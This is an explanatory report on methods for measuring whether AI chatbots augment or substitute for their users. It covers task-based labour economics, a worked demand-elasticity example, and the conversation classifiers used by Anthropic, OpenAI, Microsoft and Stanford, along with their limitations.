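# Measuring whether deployed AI systems augment or substitute for their users

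## What augmenting and substituting for a user mean

Economists and AI companies use "augmentation" for cases where a person stays engaged in a task and the AI adds to what they can do. They use "substitution" or, more often, "automation" for cases where the AI does the task in the person's place. For example, a chatbot augments a lawyer who works through the weak points of a contract with it in a long exchange, but substitutes for a lawyer who pastes in the contract and files whatever comes back.

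Since early 2025, AI companies and academic economists have been measuring this split for two main reasons. Workers whose tasks AI takes over may lose pay and bargaining power, and people who hand over more and more work may end up unable to direct or correct the systems that do it. A measure that changed before either happened would be a useful warning. But "augment" and "automate" have several meanings, and a measure based on one may not capture the others.

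### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The vocabulary comes from labour economics. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) proposed treating work as a series of separate tasks, such as moving an object or doing a calculation, and asking which of them a computer could perform. They concluded that computers could perform "routine" tasks, where a programmer can write down in advance what to do in every case. Computers had already taken over much of the calculating that bookkeepers and cashiers used to do. They could not replace people in tasks whose rules nobody could spell out, like driving through city traffic or making a persuasive argument, but they could still make the worker better. For example, a lawyer with a fast bibliographic search does better research. So the same machine substitutes for labour in one task and complements it in another, often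 within a single job. In US data for 1960 to 1998, Autor and his co-authors found that labour had been moving out of routine tasks and into nonroutine analytic and interactive ones since the 1970s, and that the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest.

The distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks no longer marks what machines can do. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) point out that modern AI learns from examples, so nobody has to write the rules first. The idea that a job is a bundle of tasks has held up better, and most current measures rely on it. *What will our economic future look like?*, an explainer from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies this idea to nursing. AI cannot bathe a patient, but it can help a nurse draft discharge instructions, and it may chart vital signs or order the ward's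 supplies without help. It also creates new work, such as checking how well an AI triages patients. Whether AI augments or replaces a nurse therefore has no single answer, because it varies by task.

Acemoglu and Restrepo, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019, describe three ways technology affects the demand for labour. Machines take tasks away from workers (the displacement effect). They also raise productivity, which makes output cheaper and can increase the need for people in the tasks that remain. And new tasks appear in which people have the advantage (the reinstatement effect). In their model, automation always lowers labour's share of an industry's value added, but it may or may not lower the total demand for labour. The reinstatement effect is substantial. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties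 that did not exist in 1940.

### A letter that takes an hour

Suppose a letter takes an office worker 60 minutes, 40 to draft and 20 to check, and AI takes over all the drafting. Labour per letter falls to a third of what it was. If the office goes on writing the same number of letters, it needs a third of the hours. But letters have become cheaper, and customers buy more of things that become cheaper, so the office may need more than a third.

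How many more depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*: roughly, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works out the consequence for cloth, and the same algebra fits letters. Total hours are the number of letters times the hours each one takes. If the price follows labour cost, it is proportional to *h*, and the number of letters sold is proportional to *h*^(−*e*). Multiplying the two gives

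total hours ∝ *h* × *h*^(−*e*) = *h*^(1−*e*)

Take an office that used to write 100 letters in 100 hours, and set *h* to one third:

| Elasticity *e* | Letters written | Hours of work | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 173 | 58 | −42% |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | none |
| 1.5 | 520 | 173 | +73% |

In every row, the AI drafts the whole letter and a person checks it. But hours of work fall by about 42% in one case and rise by about 73% in another, and nobody could tell from watching the drafting whether hours rose or fell.

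The formula assumes that the AI costs almost nothing and that the office passes its savings on to customers in full. Both assumptions make the worker's prospects look better. If the AI instead costs as much per letter as 20 minutes of the worker's time, the price falls only to two thirds of its old level, and hours drop by about 39% even with *e* = 1.5. Demand would need an elasticity of about 2.7 to keep hours where they were. If the office leaves the price unchanged, it sells no extra letters, and hours fall by two thirds whatever the elasticity.

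Elasticity of demand also changes over time, so an occupation can gain from a technology for decades and then lose from further advances in it. Bessen reports that output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so mills hired more workers. Later, most people had about as much cloth as they wanted, so further price cuts increased sales only a little and employment fell. Broadwoven textile makers employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though trade accounts for some of that loss.

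A worker's pay may also change when their hours shift from drafting to checking. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that expertise commands a high wage only when it is both necessary and scarce. If drafting was the hard part and almost anyone can check, the office can hire people at lower pay. If checking was the hard part, the worker who remains may earn more. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) cite a model by Autor and Thompson in which automating an occupation's inexpert tasks raises the wage for the remaining work, while automating its expert tasks lowers it.

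A fully delegated task, then, does not settle what happens to the worker who used to do it.

### Four meanings of the words

The letter shows the difference between who does the work and how much work there is to do. Writers on AI use "augment" and "automate" to describe at least four things: the form of an interaction, the effect on the person's ability, the effect on demand for their labour, and who makes the decisions.

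Form, meaning who does the work in a conversation, is the most common sense because it is the easiest to observe. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) counts a conversation with Claude as automation if the AI carries out the task with minimal human involvement, and as augmentation if the person and the AI collaborate. It divides these two categories into five narrower patterns. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) instead draws the line at verification. It calls a step augmented if a person checks the AI's output, and automated if the output goes into the next step unchecked. By that definition the letter is a case of augmentation, since someone spends 20 minutes checking it. But if the checking happens in a word processor, the chat contains only a request and a finished draft, which is automation as Handa and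 colleagues define it. They acknowledge that people may edit responses outside the chat window, so the true share of augmentation may be higher than they report.

Two tools can both look collaborative yet affect their users' abilities differently. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson illustrate this with imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The Aviation Maintenance Automator watches through a camera on the technician's hard hat and directs each step of the repair. The AMT Assistant (for aircraft maintenance technician) takes diagnostic data and field notes from a trained technician, recommends tests, and generates practice cases. A person and an AI work together throughout with either tool, so a record of either interaction could look collaborative. But the Automator needs only someone who can handle basic tools and follow directions, and its ultimate purpose is to take the skill out of the job,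 while the Assistant helps technicians reach expert level sooner. Because the tools are imaginary, they show only that such a difference is possible, not how often it occurs.

The same three economists illustrate the effect on demand with an electrician who swaps a hand-operated wire stripper for an electric one. The electrician still does the whole job and has lost no skill, so in form this is almost pure augmentation. Yet if the price of installing cable falls faster than the amount of installation grows, installers' wages fall. In the letter formula, *h*^(1−*e*) is likewise the same whether *h* fell because AI took over the drafting or because a better tool let the worker draft faster. Korinek and colleagues build this effect into their model of the economy. With the elasticity of 0.5 that they assume between tasks, about half of the labour that augmentation saves leaves the task, and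 the other half goes into doing more of it. Automation differs in their model because when a machine performs a piece of work outright, the whole wage bill for that piece passes to the machine's owners, however small the saving that prompted the switch.

Augmentation and substitution can also refer to who makes the decisions. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) rates conversations on a five-point scale for how much Claude decides on its own. Translations score low, even when Claude writes every word, because the original text largely determines the answer. Websites score high because someone has to choose among many possible designs. Both jobs can have the same form, with one request and one finished product. The Automator reverses the arrangement, with the technician doing all the physical work and the AI making the decisions. For concerns about people losing control of AI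 systems, this meaning matters more than form, because a person can be busy throughout a task without deciding anything.

In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage records for about 9,700 Claude users, those who delegated most to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and felt that their skills were gaining value. This is some evidence against treating delegation as a sign that a worker is in trouble, but it is weak. About 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and people can feel that their skills are gaining value without their employers paying more for them.

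### What the instruments work with

To connect AI use with jobs, researchers need a list of tasks. Most use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database with nearly 20,000 task statements, which covers around 800 occupations according to Anthropic's work on labour market impacts. The list lets researchers separate tasks within a job, such as a teacher's grading of homework, which AI can do, and managing a classroom, which it cannot. But the list is static, so it omits work that AI has only just created, such as a nurse checking AI triage.

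A conversation log is the stored record of what a user and an AI system wrote to each other. Logs record what people do with AI without relying on their memory, but they don't show what users do outside the product. Handa and colleagues, for example, could not see whether users pasted Claude's code into a program, checked its facts elsewhere, or used its output as inspiration for writing something else.

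No team can read millions of transcripts, so researchers use a classifier, a language model that receives a conversation and a question about it and returns a label. For the measures in its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude fixed questions about anonymised transcripts. The resulting percentages are therefore tallies of one model's judgements about conversations with models from the same family.

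The surface is the product through which someone reaches a model, such as a chat website or a coding tool. Businesses often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Surfaces matter because they change how people work even when the output is the same. In Anthropic's June data, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in its chat products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, contained a single human prompt.

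An agent, such as Claude Code, is an AI system that uses tools like a file editor or a web browser to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input between steps. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks of this kind, and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

The instruments built from these materials are of three kinds. Log studies classify real conversations and agent sessions, so they come closest to measuring the form of an interaction and, if they include a suitable question, who made the decisions. Exposure indices use the task list to estimate how much of each occupation AI could do or already does. They are relevant to labour demand but don't include its elasticity, and the letter example shows how much the effect on demand depends on that. Experiments give AI to some people and not to others,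 or take it away after people have used it, and are the only kind that directly tests what a person can still do alone.

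## Classifying chat conversations as automation or augmentation

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, estimates how often the AI does a task in the person's place. Handa and colleagues set out the method in the first report and found 57% augmentation and 43% automation in December 2024. Later reports use the same five labels to calculate the split, but Anthropic has changed the model that assigns them.

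### From a week of chats to a percentage

Handa and colleagues started with one million conversations from 16 to 23 December 2024 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. They included free and Pro accounts, which individuals hold, and excluded business customers. For each conversation, a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered yes or no to the question "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" The word "possibly" makes this filter broad. Planning your own meals counts because dietitians plan meals for a living, and planning a holiday counts because travel agents do that. About 23% of the conversations that passed had nothing to do with the user's work. The split between automation and augmentation therefore describes people doing tasks that workers do, whether or not they were at work.

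The next step matches each conversation to a task in O*NET. The database has 19,530 task statements, too many to fit into one prompt, so the researchers arranged them in a tree. They turned each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped statements with similar embeddings. Claude then proposed broader tasks to cover each group. The tree has 12 tasks at the top, 474 in the middle and the O*NET statements at the bottom. For each conversation, Claude picks the best of the 12, then the best of the tasks beneath it, and then a single O*NET statement. A chat about a crashing program might pass through "Program and debug computer systems and machinery" and end at a statement about correcting errors in software. Allowing up to three tasks per conversation gave similar results.

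A separate prompt is used to classify how the person and Claude worked together. Claude receives short descriptions of five collaboration patterns, writes two or three sentences of reasoning, and returns one pattern or "None". The instructions are to choose the most frequent pattern if a conversation contains several, and to use "None" liberally, since many conversations contain too little information to classify.

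Finally, to protect privacy and reduce noise, the researchers dropped every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts. They counted the conversations under each remaining task and pattern. Where several occupations share a task, they divided its conversations equally, so a task with 300 conversations and three occupations adds 100 to each occupation. Every conversation has the same weight in the overall split between automation and augmentation, so a two-line request to reformat a table counts as much as an afternoon's work on a business plan.

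### Clio, the privacy tool

These steps run inside Clio, a tool that lets Anthropic study conversations in bulk without staff reading them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A researcher writes a question, called a facet, and Clio answers it for every conversation in the sample. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of turns, and Claude answers the rest.

For open-ended facets, such as what the user wants, Clio turns the answers into embeddings and groups them with k-means clustering, which puts each answer in the group with the nearest centre. Claude names and describes each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. For facets with a fixed list of answers, such as the collaboration patterns, Clio only counts the answers. The researcher sees descriptions and percentages, and Clio leaves out any group below a minimum size.

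Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no groups that contained private data. The accuracy figure applies only to topics, and telling who did the work in a chat is probably harder than telling that the chat is about tax. The evidence for the five patterns is a separate hand check of 150 conversations.

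Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies with it. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, according to the paper's appendix (2026).

Because of this privacy, a researcher who sees an odd label cannot open the conversation to check whether it fits. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch, so its teams revise their questions over several weeks. Anthropic also warns in the appendix that Claude will give an answer about every conversation if the question requires one, even when the conversation gives no basis for it. The "None" option in Handa and colleagues'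 prompt guards against this.

### The five patterns

| Pattern | What the person does | Example | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task with minimal interaction | Asks Claude to format documentation | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Mainly reports what happened when they tried Claude's output | Pastes in one error message after another from a Python script | Automation |
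| Task iteration | Refines Claude's output over several turns | Asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it | Augmentation |
| Learning | Seeks an explanation more than a finished task | Asks how neural networks work | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check their own work | Asks whether the logic of a database query is right | Augmentation |

Directive conversations are clearly automation. Feedback loops are less obvious, because they can keep the person busy for many turns. Handa and colleagues count them as automation because Claude carries out the task, while the person mostly passes on information from the environment. Someone who pastes in an error message has not judged Claude's code or decided how to change it. A coding agent that can run the script gets the error message directly, so the same job may need only one request. In task iteration, by contrast,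 the person decides what is wrong with the draft.

The patterns tended to appear in different kinds of work. Most directive conversations involved writing or other content, including business emails, though many were schoolwork such as geometry problems. The vast majority of feedback loops were about coding. Task iteration was common in web design and in work on CVs and cover letters. Validation was the smallest category, and nearly all of it involved translation.

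Learning conversations included requests for advice on digestive health. These count as augmentation because the person asking learns something. But if that person would otherwise have paid a specialist, Claude may have substituted for the specialist. Handa and colleagues recognise that wide access to such help could greatly affect the professions concerned, but they do not study this effect. The five labels describe only the relation between Claude and its user, so they cannot be used to identify substitution for a third person.

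### Three invented conversations

Suppose a shop owner pastes in a spreadsheet formula that returns an error and asks Claude to fix it. The new formula gives a different error, which the owner pastes in, and after three more errors the formula works. Each of the owner's four follow-up messages contains only an error. This conversation is a feedback loop, and therefore automation.

A bookkeeper might ask Claude three questions about how depreciation works, then tell it to draw up the firm's depreciation schedule for the year and accept the result. Three of the four messages are requests for an explanation, and the prompt specifies the most frequent pattern, so the label should be learning and the conversation counts as augmentation. But Claude produced the whole schedule, which is the part an employer would pay for.

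A third conversation could count as either task iteration or a feedback loop. A charity manager asks for a letter to donors, tells Claude that the draft is too formal, and accepts the second version. Under the 2025 prompt this looks like task iteration, because the manager is refining the output. But in its June 2026 report, Anthropic illustrates a feedback loop with almost the same case, a request to edit an email and then make it more casual. The description of feedback loops had already become looser in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), which describes them as cases where users automate a task and "provide feedback to Claude as needed". That would cover the manager's letter.

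One of the two labels counts as automation and the other as augmentation, and requests to adjust a draft are common. If the classifier followed the looser description, the automation share could rise with no change in what people do. An example given in passing makes the line between the two patterns less clear than the table suggests, though it does not prove that Anthropic changed its prompt.

### The split since December 2024

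Anthropic has repeated the analysis several times and extended it to the API. The table shows the published figures, with the February 2026 augmentation share taken from PPC Land, a trade news site.

| Sample | Surface | Augmentation | Automation | Directive alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Claude.ai | 57% (restated as 55%) | 43% (restated as 41%) | 27% |
| March 2025 | Claude.ai | 55% | 42% | – |
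| August 2025 | Claude.ai | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | Claude.ai | 52% | 45% | 32% |
| February 2026 | Claude.ai | 53% | – | – |
| August 2025 | API | 12% | 77% | – |
| November 2025 | API | – | about 75% | 64% |
| February 2026 | API | slightly higher | sharply lower | – |

The restated figures for the first sample, which later reports date to January 2025, come from an Anthropic summary. They probably differ from the originals because they exclude conversations that fit none of the five patterns. Excluding those conversations changes 55% and 41% to 57% and 43%.

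In August 2025 automation overtook augmentation for the first time. The share of directive conversations had risen by 12 percentage points since the first sample, and most of the offsetting decline was in task iteration and learning. Appel and colleagues offered two main explanations. Better models may get a task right at the first attempt, so users have less to correct, or users may have learned what they can safely hand over. They thought that if better models simply expand the set of automated tasks, the people who do those tasks face a greater risk of displacement, but if users are learning, workers who adapt well may see higher demand and wages.

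They found some evidence that models had become more reliable. The share of conversations about creating new code more than doubled, from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share about debugging and correcting errors fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. But the user base had also changed over those months, which they acknowledged might account for some of the shift.

Part of the rise came from a change of classifier. Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled the March conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the August ones. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August data with Sonnet 3.7, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%, a rise of three points since March rather than seven. Directive use still rose significantly in the rerun, across a wide range of occupational categories, so a change in the mix of tasks does not explain the increase.

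By November augmentation was ahead again, by 52% to 45%. Most of the increase was in task iteration. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that new features, such as file creation and memory that persists between chats, may have encouraged people to work more collaboratively. They still see a slow trend towards automation, because automation's share was higher than in the first sample, but they conclude that the August spike made the trend look faster than it was.

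The evidence for that trend is weak. Anthropic had changed the classifier again, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It describes the effect of such changes as modest, but a change of classifier in August had moved the automation share by four points, which is as much as the share fell from August to November and as much as it rose from the first sample to November.

The timing of the samples is another problem, because each covered about a week and the first ended two days before Christmas. Anthropic reported that coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% over the same period, as new and more casual users signed up. The small rise in augmentation in February came from learning and validation. Simple factual questions, such as those about sports results or the weather,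 had also become more common. If the classifier labels these questions as learning, augmentation can rise without anyone working more closely with Claude.

February 2026 is the latest point in the series. The main text of the June 2026 report has no new overall split, although it uses the automation share to compare survey respondents. In mid-November, Anthropic's public dashboard for the index still showed 26 June as its last update. Anthropic also switched from one-week samples to continuous sampling in the June report, which should make seasonal swings easier to spot but makes new figures harder to compare with old ones.

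### Why the API looks so automated

On the API, 77% of the August 2025 records showed automation and 12% augmentation. When Appel and colleagues compared the API with Claude.ai task by task, automation was the more common mode in 97% of tasks on the API and 47% on Claude.ai. They attributed this to how businesses use an API, where a company's software supplies the context, Claude does the task, and the result goes straight to a customer or another program. Typical uses in November 2025 included writing personalised sales emails, drafting replies to business correspondence and sorting emails into categories.

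The gap between Claude.ai and the API may also come partly from how Anthropic stores the data, though nobody has published an estimate of how much. A Claude.ai record can contain a whole conversation, but an API record is a single prompt and a single response. Appel and colleagues explain in the January 2026 report that API requests reach Anthropic with nothing to link them to earlier exchanges. A long collaboration through a company's own chat window therefore arrives as a series of separate pairs, giving the classifier less evidence of someone refining an answer over several turns. Like chat logs, API records also leave out any later editing.

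In February 2026 the automation share on the API fell sharply while augmentation rose only slightly, so more records must have fitted neither category. Coding work was moving to the API at the time, and Claude Code had come to supply a large share of the sampled traffic. Claude Code splits a job into many small calls, and Anthropic labels each as a separate task. A single call may contain too little information for the classifier to categorize it, so the fall is poor evidence that businesses had started to delegate less.

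Some fully automated uses grew over the same months. The share of API traffic devoted to sales outreach at least doubled between November and February, as did the share devoted to monitoring markets and proposing trades.

### Who delegates more

Averages for all of Claude.ai hide differences between countries. Appel and colleagues measured adoption by dividing a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A value of 1 means the two shares are equal. In August 2025 the figure was 3.62 for the United States and 0.27 for India. Users in countries with low adoption delegated more, but they also used Claude for different things. Coding made up more than half of use in India, for example, compared with about a third worldwide.

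To allow for this, the researchers calculated each country's expected automation share, which is the share it would have if its users automated each task as often as users worldwide do. For example, if half of a country's conversations concern a task that users worldwide automate 60% of the time, and the other half concern a task they automate 40% of the time, its expected share is 50%. The researchers then used regression to remove the variation that the expected share predicted from each country's actual automation share and from its adoption figure, and compared what remained.

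Countries with higher adoption still had lower automation shares, by about three percentage points for each extra point on the adoption index. Adoption accounted for about 39% of the remaining variation between countries. The analysis covered only countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample.

Adjusting for tasks cannot remove differences within a task. Two people may both be writing a program, one for homework and the other for an employer, and they may have different reasons to delegate it. This could affect comparisons between countries, because Appel and colleagues found in November 2025 that coursework made up a larger share of use in poorer countries than in richer ones. Automated accounts can also distort a region's figures. In Utah, a notable fraction of activity may have come from coordinated abuse, and the state's directive share was much higher than average, though the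 researchers' checks suggested that their results did not depend on this.

The country analysis offers only tentative explanations for why people in high-adoption countries delegate less. Culture and economic conditions may play a role. Early adopters everywhere may also prefer to automate, and they would make up most of the users in a country where few people use Claude.

Later data on individual users led Anthropic to back away from its hypothesis that experienced, sophisticated users automate more. Its study of February 2026 conversations compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users iterated more, were much less likely to give Claude directive requests, and were seven percentage points more likely to be using it for work.

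One possible explanation is that people learn to get better results by working with Claude. Longer-standing users had more successful conversations, by about five percentage points overall and about three when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks. But Claude itself judged success, and Anthropic's published comparison of delegation is a simple difference between the two groups, without the controls it used for success. People who joined early may always have worked differently, perhaps because many were programmers. Those who found Claude unhelpful may have left, and the data include only people who stayed. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same users over time.

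Whatever the cause, a difference in automation rates between longer-standing and newer users can move the overall split even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose longer-standing users automate 40% of their conversations and newer users 50%. If newer users' share of conversations grows from a fifth to a half, the overall automation share rises from 42% to 45%. That three-point rise is as large as the one between March and August 2025 when the same model labels both samples.

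## Other ways of labelling the same conversations

Anthropic calculates its automation share by using a classifier to label how a person and Claude worked together. Researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and Stanford University have used classifiers to answer other questions, with very different results. A Stanford team found that AI was in charge of 18% of conversations on Claude.ai in spring 2026, only months after Anthropic had counted 45% of conversations there as automation.

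### Asking, doing and expressing

OpenAI's scheme labels what the user wants. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a representative sample from ChatGPT's consumer product. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, such as which of two mortgages is cheaper. "Doing" means requesting an output, such as a letter to the lender or some code. "Expressing" means sharing a view or feeling without wanting information, advice or an output.

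David Deming, a co-author, described the method in the newsletter Forklightning. GPT-5 labelled one message at a time, with the previous ten messages as context. The team chose this over labelling whole conversations, which would have given more context, because many people use ChatGPT in a single ongoing conversation that jumps between topics. To validate the prompts, the team compared GPT-5's labels with human judgements of messages from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their logs.

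eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives the overall split as 49% Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. Among work messages Doing comes first, with 56%. Later studies agree that work is different. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that people are more than twice as likely to be Doing at work as outside it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of chats from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also found that work conversations were disproportionately Doing.

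The mix of work and personal use also affects the trend. In Forklightning, Deming reports that Asking and Doing were about equal in mid-2024, but a year later Asking had reached 52% and Doing had declined. Anthropic found a jump in directive conversations at around the same time. Deming attributes the difference partly to the prompts, but mainly to Anthropic counting only messages that match a job task. Over that year, ChatGPT's non-work messages grew eightfold and its work messages 3.4-fold, so work fell from about half of all messages to 27%. If 56% of work messages and a third of other messages were Doing throughout, the overall Doing share would fall from about 45% to 39%, even though people delegated at work at the same rate.

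Doing and Asking don't correspond to automation and augmentation. Someone who takes their own paragraph through ten rounds of editing sends ten Doing messages, but Anthropic's classifier would probably label the whole exchange task iteration, which counts as augmentation. OpenAI counts messages, so the exchange also has ten times the weight of a single request. Asking can also take work away from people, for example when a question about a lease replaces a visit to a solicitor.

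The results depend on the choice of users as well as the choice of labels. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) applied OpenAI's three labels to 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia. They found 74.8% Doing, compared with 39.8% in OpenAI's global data. They suggest that Australians in the sample use ChatGPT more to get tasks done, but warn that the two datasets differ in ways nobody controlled for. People who seek out a free chatbot on a research site may do so because they have a task for it. The sample is also unlikely to represent Australia well, since 11% of its conversations are in Persian. Ma and colleagues did not check the reused intent classifier against human labels, so classification errors could explain some of the gap. OpenAI's global data are biased in the other direction because the company excludes enterprise accounts and its coding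 agent, Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably understates business and technical use.

### The user's goal and the AI's action

Microsoft's scheme gives each conversation two sets of labels, one for what the user is trying to do and one for what the AI does to help. If the chatbot explains how to clear a jammed printer, the user's goal is to repair equipment and the AI's action is to give technical advice.

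Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, applied it to about 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free Microsoft chatbot, from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample. The other half had a thumbs up or thumbs down from the user, which the researchers used only as evidence of success. Their labels were O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", such as responding to customer inquiries. These activities are broader than task statements and apply across occupations. GPT-4o summarised the goal and the action in O*NET's style. An embedding model then ranked the 332 activities by similarity to each summary, and GPT-4o decided which matched, 20 at a time.

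On average, a conversation had about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's. In 40% of conversations, the two sides shared no activity. Users were mostly trying to learn, communicate or write something, while the AI mostly explained, taught and advised.

Microsoft's label for the AI's action helps identify when the AI substitutes for someone other than the user, which Anthropic's five patterns miss. When a user asks for health advice, the label records the AI's work as advising, but it can't show whether the user would otherwise have paid a specialist.

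The labels are only moderately reliable. The researchers compared them with human annotations for 195 conversations and found agreement well above 90%, but that figure is easy to reach when so few labels apply. If three of the 332 activities match a conversation, a labeller who answers no for every activity is right 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was about 0.51 between two people and 0.40 between people and the model. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to unclear boundaries between activities, and often there is no right answer. This may also explain some of the 40% of conversations with no overlap, because GPT-4o can choose different labels for nearly the same activity on the two sides.

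To get from conversations to jobs, the researchers calculate an AI applicability score for each occupation *i*. On the user's side it is

score*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* [*fⱼ* ≥ 0.05%] × *cⱼ* × *sⱼ* × *wᵢⱼ*

The sum covers the occupation's work activities *j*. The bracket is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use and 0 otherwise. The completion rate *c* is the share of conversations involving the activity in which a classifier judged that the AI finished the user's task. The scope *s* is the share of those conversations in which the AI could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight *w* reflects the activity's importance to the occupation.

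For example, a job might consist of answering customers (50% of the weight), writing reports (30%) and moving stock (20%). If Copilot completes 80% of the conversations about answering customers and has at least moderate scope in 50%, that activity adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20 to the user-side score. If the rates for reports are 90% and 60%, they add 0.16. Moving stock doesn't come up in the chats and adds nothing, so the user-side score is 0.36. The researchers calculate an AI-side score in the same way, after adjusting the weights for physical work that a chatbot cannot do, and average the two.

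Media and communication workers score 0.38, computer occupations 0.29, and home health aides and nursing assistants 0.04. An activity that makes up 0.06% of use counts as much as one that makes up 6%. This keeps the habits of Copilot's users from dominating the score, but it also makes the absolute numbers depend heavily on the threshold, so comparisons between occupations are more meaningful. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has started using the scores in its own categories of AI exposure.

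Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that people in occupations with relatively high AI-side scores, such as those in media and finance, are more likely to delegate tasks to AI, and that food preparation workers are more likely to use it as an assistant. They infer this from activities, because the scores don't depend on who was chatting. Financial advisers could get a high AI-side score because members of the public ask Copilot about their savings, even if no adviser delegates anything to it. The two scores are also strongly correlated, so an occupation's lean towards one side is only a small difference between them.

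The researchers call it a mistake to conclude that high AI-side scores mean lost jobs and high user-side scores mean better pay. They cite cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers but made branches cheaper to run. Banks then opened more branches and the number of tellers rose, which is the same demand effect as in the letter example.

A newer Microsoft study, *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), applied the method to 105,000 conversations that people had with M365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, in February 2026. Nearly all of them were about work. The study found an average of 1.68 activities per conversation on the user's side and 3.26 on the AI's, almost the same two-to-one ratio as in 2024. It describes the AI's role as generally assistive, because the activities most specific to the AI's side involved advising, helping with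 paperwork and providing information. But a count of activities doesn't measure how much of the work each side did. The sample also leaves out requests made inside a document or inbox, such as a click to summarise an email thread, where people may well delegate more.

### Who leads the conversation

The Human Agency Scale comes closest to a direct question about human control. It has five levels, from H1, where AI acts alone, to H5, where a person is involved throughout. Its designers treat H1 and H2 as automation and H3 to H5 as augmentation. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, applied it to 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. Anthropic ran the questions through Clio, and the Stanford researchers received only aggregated results. They wrote and refined the questions on WildChat, and they use WildChat conversations to illustrate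 the levels:

| Level | What the classifier's instructions describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | AI handles the task entirely on its own | A story from a one-sentence request |
| H2 | AI needs minimal human input to do its best | A modern remake of a silent film, then three scenes from it |
| H3 | Person and AI are equal partners and do better than either alone | A chat about which synthesizer is on a record, in which the user corrects the AI by ear |
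| H4 | AI requires human input to complete the task | Pages of pasted instructions, then a request for a guide to knowing your authentic self |
| H5 | AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | No clear case |

About 72% of conversations were H4, 18.2% were H1 or H2, and the remaining 10% or so were H3 or H5. The AI-led share varied widely between tasks. It was 58.7% for making slide decks, 53.3% for converting documents between formats and 42.9% for making spreadsheets, but 4.9% for personal medical guidance and 4.2% for troubleshooting consumer hardware. Around four in ten slide deck conversations were not AI-led, and Shao and colleagues conclude that the task alone does not determine how much control a person keeps.

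The H4 result is less reassuring than its label, "human leads, AI assists". The instructions define H4 only as a task for which the AI requires human input, which is true of any task given to a chatbot. In the H4 example, the user sets elaborate rules for how the AI should respond, but the AI writes the entire guide. The low figures for medical guidance and hardware are open to a similar doubt. Like the technician with the imaginary Aviation Maintenance Automator, a person who resets a router by following Claude's instructions supplies all the information and does all the physical work, yet Claude may be making every decision.

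### Why 18% and 45% can both be right

Anthropic's 45% automation share, from November 2025, is about 27 points higher than the 18%. Feedback loops could account for nearly half of that gap. Anthropic's automation share combines directive conversations and feedback loops, and directive conversations made up 32% of the November sample, which leaves about 13% for feedback loops. Troubleshooting a laptop often takes the form of a feedback loop, and the Stanford classifier almost never rated hardware troubleshooting as AI-led. If it rated every feedback loop H3 or above, the 18% should be compared with 32% instead of 45%.

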